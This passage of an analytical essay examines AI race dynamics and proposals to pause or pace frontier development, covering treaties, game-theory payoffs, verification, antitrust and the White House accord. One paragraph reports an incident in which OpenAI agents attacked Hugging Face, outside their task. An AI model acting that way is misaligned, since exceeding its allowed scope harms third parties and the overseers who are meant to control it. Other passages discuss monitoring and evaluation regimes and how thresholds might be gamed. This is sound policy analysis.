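In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon among the other early signatories, and the institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

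The race matters less to this demand for a ban, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as dangerous if a single company built it without rushing. The race is mainly the reason a ban would have to apply to everyone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep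 it in a monitored facility. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also included a moratorium and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that the treaty bans today. They call the need for research limits "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one". The statement concerns what a ban would need in order to work, and leaves open whether a ban is worth those limits.

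### What each kind of pause assumes about rivals

A developer can pause alone without anyone's permission, but how much good the pause does depends on what its rivals do next. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter as much as a shared rule would.

A government can stop all the developers on its territory, but it can't be sure how developers abroad will respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. That assumes Chinese developers would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, which ChinaTalk's estimates make doubtful.

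The pause itself might also help foreign rivals. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expects the researchers who care least about safety to move to countries without a pause, illegal labs to rent computers abroad, and other governments to invest more in the hope of taking the lead. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that the leading labs might try to leave the United States if its rules were very strict. Export controls on chips could slow countries that didn't pause, but only until they had good chips of their own.

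Scher and colleagues estimate that even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, so they want the halt to cover every country. A worldwide halt would leave no outside rival, but almost every government would have to join, and somebody would have to catch the ones that cheat. Scher and colleagues think the two superpowers could persuade most other countries with security guarantees and access to permitted AI, and could threaten the rest with sanctions. Belrose thinks a global pause is very unlikely, because each country would benefit so much from refusing to sign, or from signing and cheating. She adds that a world authority strong enough to enforce a pause might become a permanent tyranny.

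Belrose's first objection is itself a prediction of a race. She thinks the competition that makes a halt seem necessary would also prevent one.

### Why the fiercest races are the hardest to stop

The earlier invented example shows how this works. A side's own safe win is worth 100, and the risk of disaster is 10% if both sides go slowly and 30% if one races alone. The less a side values a rival's safe win, the more it has at stake in the contest.

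| Value of a rival's safe win | Score if both go slowly | Score for racing alone | Gain from breaking a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 70 | −2 |
| 40 | 63 | 70 | 7 |
| 0 | 45 | 70 | 25 |

When each side values a rival's win at 60, going slowly scores higher whatever the rival does, so neither side has to be stopped from racing. At 40, both sides race, though both would do better if they paused. Each would gain 7 by breaking a voluntary pause, so an outside authority would have to threaten a loss greater than 7. At 0, the threatened loss would have to exceed 25. The less each side values a rival's win, the less reliable its promise to pause and the larger the penalty needed to enforce it.

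A government can enforce a pause on companies, but a government that fears China may be no more willing to stop its companies than the companies are to stop themselves. A pause among governments would have no enforcer unless they created one.

The difficulty may be solvable because governments and companies have different interests. A company considers its own losses in a catastrophe but can ignore most of the harm to everyone else. A government answers for a whole population, so it may want a halt that none of its companies would choose.

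Governments can also change their minds about the danger, and Scher and colleagues' plan depends on this. They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they believe leaders would act if they understood the risk. In effect, they predict that states will race for as long as they underestimate the danger, which is a much weaker claim than that states will race whatever happens. In the example, suppose each side values a rival's win at 40 and comes to think that racing alone carries a 40% risk of disaster instead of 30%. Breaking the pause then scores 60, and keeping it scores 63. Bitter enemies, who value each other's win at 0, would do better to keep the pause only if the risk were above 55%.

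By November 2026 the two governments had discussed the dangers of AI but had not limited how fast anyone could develop it. That is some progress, but far less than the treaty needs.

### Spending a lead

Another common objection to a pause is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this to companies as well as countries. It argues that the companies most likely to obey a pause are those that care most about safety, so a badly enforced pause mainly hurts them.

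How much this matters depends on how much safer the world would be if a careful developer won. Scher and colleagues think that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so in their view one built by a careful developer would be little safer than one built by a careless developer. Someone who thinks that alignment is difficult but achievable for a conscientious company has much more reason to worry about a careless company overtaking it.

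A leader can also pause without being overtaken if the pause is shorter than its lead. If China were two years behind, a pause of just under two years would, in theory, give safety researchers that time to work and still leave America ahead. *Pause For Thought* calls this a "surgical pause". But nobody knows exactly how long a lead is, or how close the leader is to building something dangerous.

A leader that is unsure how large its lead is can still have good reason to use some of it for safety work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe system scores 100 if the leader builds it and 40 if a rival does, and that a disaster scores 0. The leader is about to finish a very powerful system with a 30% chance of disaster, so finishing at once scores 0.7 × 100 = 70. Three months of safety work would cut the danger to 20%, but there is a 10% chance that a rival is closer than it looks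 and finishes first. The rival is careless and would cause a disaster half the time, so that outcome scores 0.5 × 40 = 20. Waiting scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74, so the leader should wait.

Although the rival in this example never slows down, waiting is still the leader's better choice as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in six. If the leader thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster, the limit falls to one in eight. A worried leader should take a shorter pause, and should skip it entirely only if it is very unsure of its lead or expects very little from three months of safety work.

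This gives governments an advantage over companies. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them can pause for long without falling behind, and the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 lasted only weeks. If the US government stopped them all at once, the pause could last as long as the country's lead over China, which is longer than any one company's lead over the others.

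A developer with a lead also has to decide when to use it. AI Impacts argues that extra time is most useful just before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the problems. Pausing too early may use up the lead before anyone can see those problems.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a developer that waits for the last safe moment may miss it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which is much more intrusive than controlling who trains the next one. Anthropic's experience supports their worry, because its biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Waiting makes sense only if tests will give a clear enough warning, and so far they often haven't.

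### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

A pause in training would not necessarily stop chips from improving. Belrose points out that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power by the end, and developers could train far more powerful models almost at once. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Belrose thinks a sudden jump in capability is especially dangerous because researchers make AI safer by testing each model and fixing its problems before the next one.

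The size of the jump would depend on what had been holding progress back. AI Impacts describes two extreme cases. In one, a developer that stops for six months quickly returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old speed and stays six months behind where it would have been.

A pause can cause some loss of lead and some overhang, but not the full amount of both, which is a problem for anyone who raises both as objections. If a developer six months ahead pauses for six months while its rival continues, and then resumes at its old speed, it loses its whole lead but there is no sudden jump in capabilities. If it instead makes up all the lost progress, it regains its lead but there is a jump of six months' progress. If it makes up half, it has a three-month lead and a jump of three months' progress.

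AI Impacts thinks complete recovery from a pause is unrealistic. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next one, and each new model brings in money, staff and investment that help build its successor. A developer that stopped would miss all of this.

The history of other technologies offers little support for the idea of a jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a follow-up to the AI Impacts post, describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress, which then jumped back to the old trend. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly changed between 1939 and 1963, then rose very quickly once drivers could get jet engines, developed for aircraft in the meantime. Even then, it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

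Ending a pause may not set off a sudden burst of AI development, because governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed the following year under strict guidelines. If AI followed that pattern, developers couldn't use all their new chips at once. But this reply strengthens a different worry, that a temporary pause would become permanent. A critic can't consistently predict both a sudden end to the ban and a permanent ban.

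*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would reduce demand for new chips, research and staff, so these would improve more slowly. A commenter on the post disagreed and estimated that after a three-year pause the largest training run could be about 32,000 times bigger. The estimate multiplies 64-fold gains from both chips and algorithms by an eightfold rise in spending. The chip figure looks far too high, since three years at the rate Belrose cites would bring about a 2.3-fold gain. The commenter's argument that companies would still want better chips to run their existing models is more convincing.

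The risk of a jump therefore depends heavily on what a pause covers. *We're Not Ready*, a post from the same period, supports a pause that covers building the most useful chips and finding better algorithms as well as large training runs, which would let much less unused progress build up. Belrose replies that governments would find it much harder to stop work on hardware, because so many other industries use it. A simple cap on large training runs is easier to agree on, but it is also the pause most likely to end in a jump. Governments could reduce that risk by raising the cap gradually.

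### The 2023 debate

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on whether to pause AI development. *Pause For Thought* reports that everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was possible and whether it would help.

Many of the debate's participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Some participants wanted to delay a pause until AI was closer to being dangerous, others wanted a halt that lasted until regulators were ready, and a few wanted to stop altogether. Belrose thought that nearly any pause governments were likely to adopt would make a catastrophe more likely.

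Participants drew opposite lessons from the same history. One took the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that countries won't hold back from a powerful technology. Another pointed out that arms treaties had kept down the number of nuclear states, and that governments had successfully banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

The participants disagreed partly because some were more worried than others. Belrose thought alignment research was going well, while others thought it had barely begun. But one participant concluded afterwards that nearly all the differences were about predictions rather than values. The participants disagreed about whether safety research needs more powerful models, whether rivals would join a pause, and what would happen when it ended. Someone could be very frightened of AI and still oppose a pause because of how they answered those questions.

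Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and justifies a halt that might last decades. The essay's author put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, yet he favoured only short, carefully designed pauses. This was because he thought a world that never built advanced AI had a more than 50% chance of ruin or severe decline within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. That figure is a pessimistic guess, but anyone who recommends a very long halt needs some view of how dangerous the wait would be.

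MIRI's case has a similar gap. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues at length that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the policy needs two further claims, which the book argues much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. Scher and colleagues address both. Their argument for acting now is stronger, because every year of delay puts more chips in more places and makes it harder for inspectors to find them all. Their argument that a treaty would work still depends on persuading governments that currently want to win the race.

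## Does a race justify an agreement to slow down together?

People who want a treaty to halt AI development expect most developers to stop only if forced. An agreement to slow down would require less of developers. Its supporters think each developer would choose to slow down if it were sure that the others had done the same. This belief is consistent with predicting that developers will race until they have that assurance.

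### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* contains a version of this argument. It is a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

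The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They also didn't promise that their companies would use the option. Most of them couldn't have promised this, because they don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Such knowledge can be enough to stop a race that is a stag hunt, but not one that is a prisoner's dilemma.

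Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in his comment, writing that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in the year showed that his claim was too strong, at least for stops of a few weeks.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September, Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, but not to stop training them.

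He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he wrote, was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models have faults worth studying, and he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

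Amodei also thought there was now less time. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the agents were being tested with their safeguards deliberately switched off, and that Amodei doesn't explain how he got from this attack to his forecast. The objection weakens his case for urgency, but not his argument about the value of extra research time.

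Amodei moved from rejecting a slowdown to recommending one because he changed his mind about how soon AI would become dangerous and how much safety researchers could do with more time. Both are premises that link the prediction of a race to a policy. None of his reasons was a new prediction about rivals, and AI companies were already competing in 2023.

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities without slowing research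 would not address Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi replied that this is an objection to a pause without China, and asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If he would still refuse, the race isn't his main reason for carrying on.

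### The Manhattan Trap

Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that trying to win a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The title refers to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project, which some Americans want to imitate.

Katzke and Futerman begin by granting what advocates of a race assume. On this view, superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow from these assumptions, without defending them.

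The race might start a war. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might escape this danger. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The leader might hide its project, but a project this large would leave traces in electricity use, construction and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

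Good security doesn't solve the problem. It can stop a rival from keeping up by stealing the leader's research, but a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack.

If the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, as assumed, it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, Katzke and Futerman argue, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain such an advantage. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Losing control would also be especially bad, since by assumption the system could defeat any army.

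Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower everyone else in their own country. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts the assumptions and recommends speed. It doesn't undermine the Trump administration's hope of having the largest AI industry, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They decline to estimate how likely a loss of control is. They show that a race is more dangerous if its advocates' assumptions are true, but a government could agree and still judge the danger worth accepting.

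### Trust or temptation

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The table shows their illustrative payoffs next to an invented variation that changes one number.

| This country | Its rival | Trust dilemma | Invented variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
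| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

By Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The main task for diplomats is to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one country credibly promises to hold back if the other does.

This advice fails in the variation, which is a prisoner's dilemma. There, a developer's payoff from racing is 1 higher than from holding back if the rival races, and 2 higher if the rival holds back. Proof that the rival is holding back therefore makes racing more tempting. An agreement would have to punish cheating as well as reveal it.

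If one country secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out in time to race as well, each ends up with 1. Cheating is then worse on average than keeping the agreement if the chance of discovery is above 2 in 11, or about 18%. If winning alone were worth 30 instead of 12, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 69%, so a larger prize requires much better inspectors.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND model starts from a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can be stable in it too if the risk is high enough. In the table, a higher risk would lower the value of winning alone from 12 to below 10, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The two papers therefore conflict less than their labels suggest. Which game two governments are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is and how much they want to win.

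Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on their assumption that governments care above all about survival, which lets them rank winning alone far below mutual restraint. A government that also wanted to dominate its rival, or to spread its own political system, might prefer to win alone.

In another example from their paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, even though it thinks China probably won't. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too, whereas with the payoffs in the table it would need to be only 11% sure. Officials who see less risk of losing control would need more convincing inspections, because at a 2% risk they would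 have to be 98% sure that China would hold back.

### Threatening sabotage

Countries could also try to restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country made a threatening bid for superintelligence, the others would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

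Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this position because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also recommend measures to keep it stable, such as making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened country to consider attacking. Katzke and Futerman treat that danger as a reason to agree not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of an attack will prevent the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone carries no penalty for racing, but the threat of attack could add one.

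Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in 2025 that comparing the threat of sabotage to nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A country that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers were doing. It might strike after the rival already had superintelligence, or strike too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The target could also move its work to hidden or better-protected sites, which would make the threat less credible and the rival's progress harder to see.

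Katzke and Futerman add that a country might be more likely to launch a cyberattack or a conventional strike because it thinks it could keep the attack limited, even though the attack might still escalate. The attacks on race leaders in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' war games suggest that a threat to attack could be credible, but fear of an attack evidently hadn't persuaded those leaders to stop.

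### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement avoids some of these dangers, but only if each party can tell whether the others are keeping it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things that Amodei suggested companies could limit: the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has from its buildings, electricity use and chip purchases, but they can't see what it does with the chips.

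Katzke and Futerman expected verification to be manageable because they thought a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and, like the weapons that countries have successfully inspected, would not be part of the ordinary economy. By 2026 this looked doubtful. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worried about automated research at companies that also sell chatbots and programming tools. From outside a data centre, an inspector can't tell whether a model is being used to serve customers or to develop the next model.

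Amodei wrote that evaluators inside a company can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to follow, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. But Anthropic and OpenAI have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. China and the United States would be even more reluctant to admit each other's inspectors, because inspectors checking whether a model was being trained too fast might learn how to copy it.

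The parties would also need to agree on what counts as too fast. Holland & Knight describe a system of checkpoints, in which a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer went further. The developer might try to make the model score just below the threshold. thezvi similarly worries that, under Amodei's plan to require risk reports, a company could write a report that satisfied the rules while ignoring their spirit.

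### Would China join?

Amodei wants to coordinate with China while continuing to deny it advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also supports measures against model theft and distillation. The Global Times called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

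Chip controls could make China either less or more willing to agree to slow down. If they would keep China behind even after it signed an agreement, signing would offer it safety but not equality, which makes joining less attractive. But the controls also make a race harder for China to win, so it has less to gain by refusing. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might accept those terms, but one that mainly wanted to catch up would not. The US government could find out which it faces by proposing a limit that would bind both countries, but it has not yet done so.

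Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Whether that is true depends on how much extra time he wants. Suppose American companies slow to three-quarters of their present speed and Chinese companies don't slow down. A six-month lead would then last two years. By that point the slowdown would have delayed American progress by six months, the same as a six-month halt. A lead of six or seven months is therefore too short to provide the extra year or two of research that Amodei hopes for, unless Chinese developers slow down too.

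American companies might slow down together without signing an agreement. If ChinaTalk is right that the gap between the two countries would roughly double without American work to follow, the United States might be able to slow down for about a year without losing its lead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does and doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own. On that view, American companies could begin with a moderate slowdown and see how China responds, but a longer one would still require China's cooperation or much tighter controls.

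### May competitors agree to slow down?

Competition law may prevent American companies from making even a domestic agreement. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

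Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a promise to slow down as a restriction on output. If the court saw no other purpose in the agreement, it would class the agreement with price fixing, and the companies' concern for safety would probably not protect them. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable, though every company would then remain free to race.

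On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of making an illegal deal that reduces the value of paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent paying users across the country.

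Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July statement. The employees wrote in it that competition discouraged their companies from slowing down. The plaintiffs cite the statement as a sign that the companies were planning to slow down together.

An essay followed by a few approving posts is weak evidence of a deal. Musk didn't expect research to slow, and Google continued to release models through the autumn. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose, because any company that discusses the pace of development with a rival may be creating evidence for the next lawsuit.

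Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Either route might achieve much of what Amodei wants. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms could pace themselves without an agreement because each saw the other's progress. AI companies could host evaluators and publish their progress without consulting one another, and each could then decide how to react.

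A law would be more reliable, and Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. Since laws take time, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety in the meantime. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from legislators, regulators and smaller technology companies, who fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

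### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that takes his side, argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups cannot. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted evaluators and wants governments to impose them on everyone else. Il Foglio argues that this would turn a burden on Anthropic into a burden on its competitors.

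A rule that applied only to frontier developers would spare most start-ups, but not the few that might one day challenge the leaders. How much it protected the leaders would depend on what it limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 60. If the law lets each company improve by at most 20% a year, a leader that improves by the full 20% stays at least two-thirds ahead. If the law instead sets a ceiling that starts at 100 and rises by 20% a year, a follower that improves by 50% a year reaches it in the third year. Critics who fear a cartel therefore have reason to want Congress to choose a rising ceiling, which helps rivals catch up, over a cap on each company's growth, which protects the leaders.

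They also have reason to ask who the inspectors would be. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR has personal and financial ties to Anthropic's circle, and says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An inspector that receives that much money from a company may hesitate to criticise it. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the inspectors and charging the companies for them.

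Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its models did more. In November, in a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI legislation. This position is hard to explain as an attempt to shelter Anthropic, although other parts of his plan could still favour the company.

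A company may also profit from a rule that the public needs. The economist Bruce Yandle described the alliances behind such rules as "bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers favoured bans on selling alcohol to protect their illegal trade, while Baptists favoured them on moral grounds. Il Foglio remarks that with Amodei the bootlegger and the preacher are the same person. If so, his interests are a good reason to check his evidence and the design of his rules, but they don't show that a slowdown would fail to improve safety.

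### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its own models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are hacking into other systems, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses it, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

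Companies that follow the accord may well become safer. They will also meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open making the commitments law. But nobody can enforce the commitments in court, and several important companies stayed out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

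The accord also leaves out what the July signatories had asked for. They wanted a way to pace development across the whole frontier because no company could easily slow down by itself. The companies agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but they accepted no limit on speed. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so a company that slowed down would not learn from the accord whether its rivals had too.

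At the signing of the AI "constitution", Trump repeated his slogan about winning and added that there would probably be no second place. He did not present it as a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei signed the accord, and in a November essay he credited it with encouraging companies to take steps like his embedded evaluators. He also asked for legislation with speed limits, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

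## Can predicting a race help to cause one?

An agreement to slow down depends on what each side expects of the other, and public predictions help shape those expectations. A government that keeps hearing that its rival will never slow down has less reason to seek an agreement, so the prediction could help cause the race it describes.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay for a prediction that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

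### From a forecast to a race

Suppose that neither the United States nor China is racing to build superintelligence. A forecast could start a race in five steps:

1. An influential forecaster predicts that China will race.
2. American officials become less confident that China would hold back.
3. They spend more on AI, shorten safety tests or cut off China's supply of chips.
4. Chinese officials notice, conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, and speed up.
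5. American analysts report that China is speeding up, and the forecaster appears to have been right.

In the earlier stag hunt with invented numbers, a forecast could cause a race by modestly lowering each side's confidence that the other will go slowly. Each side should go slowly only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If both are 75% sure, going slowly has an expected value of 62.2 and racing 61.9, so both go slowly and each gets 71.25. If a widely believed forecast then puts the chance that a rival will race at 40%, their confidence falls to 60%. Racing now has an expected value of 57 and going slowly 56.75, so both race and each gets 37.5. The same forecast would not change either side's choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

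A race can start even if nobody wants one, because in a security dilemma each side may think it is only defending itself. Unlike Merton's prophecy, which starts from a false belief, a security dilemma requires only uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A prediction of racing can make the dilemma worse, because officials who accept it will tend to read ambiguous evidence, such as a new data centre, as a sign of racing. Rendall and colleagues therefore think that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted, even if it isn't racing now.

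### Rhetoric and reality

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. They considered dangers such as developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage collaboration. But they acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The talk may therefore have been a result of competition as well as a cause of it.

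*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their distinction and argues that a race, whether "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue less likely. It recommends no longer dividing the world into insiders and outsiders. That might help governments, but companies would still compete for customers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which is about a race to a superintelligence that would give the winner lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his summary of the scenario's assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can eventually hold its advantage indefinitely. He finds it plausible that AI could reach such a point, but he calls the story that China is already racing towards it a fiction. Transformer's *How Silicon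 Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, reports that he considers the story dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

The two parts of his view are consistent. If the winner might dominate everyone else, Chinese leaders who came to believe this would have a strong reason to join the race. Grace Werner made this argument in Palladium in August 2024. She also wrote that leaders who expected to lose might instead try to stop everyone's progress. The prediction of a race could then help to start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips and which those leaders might try to seize.

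### The missile gap

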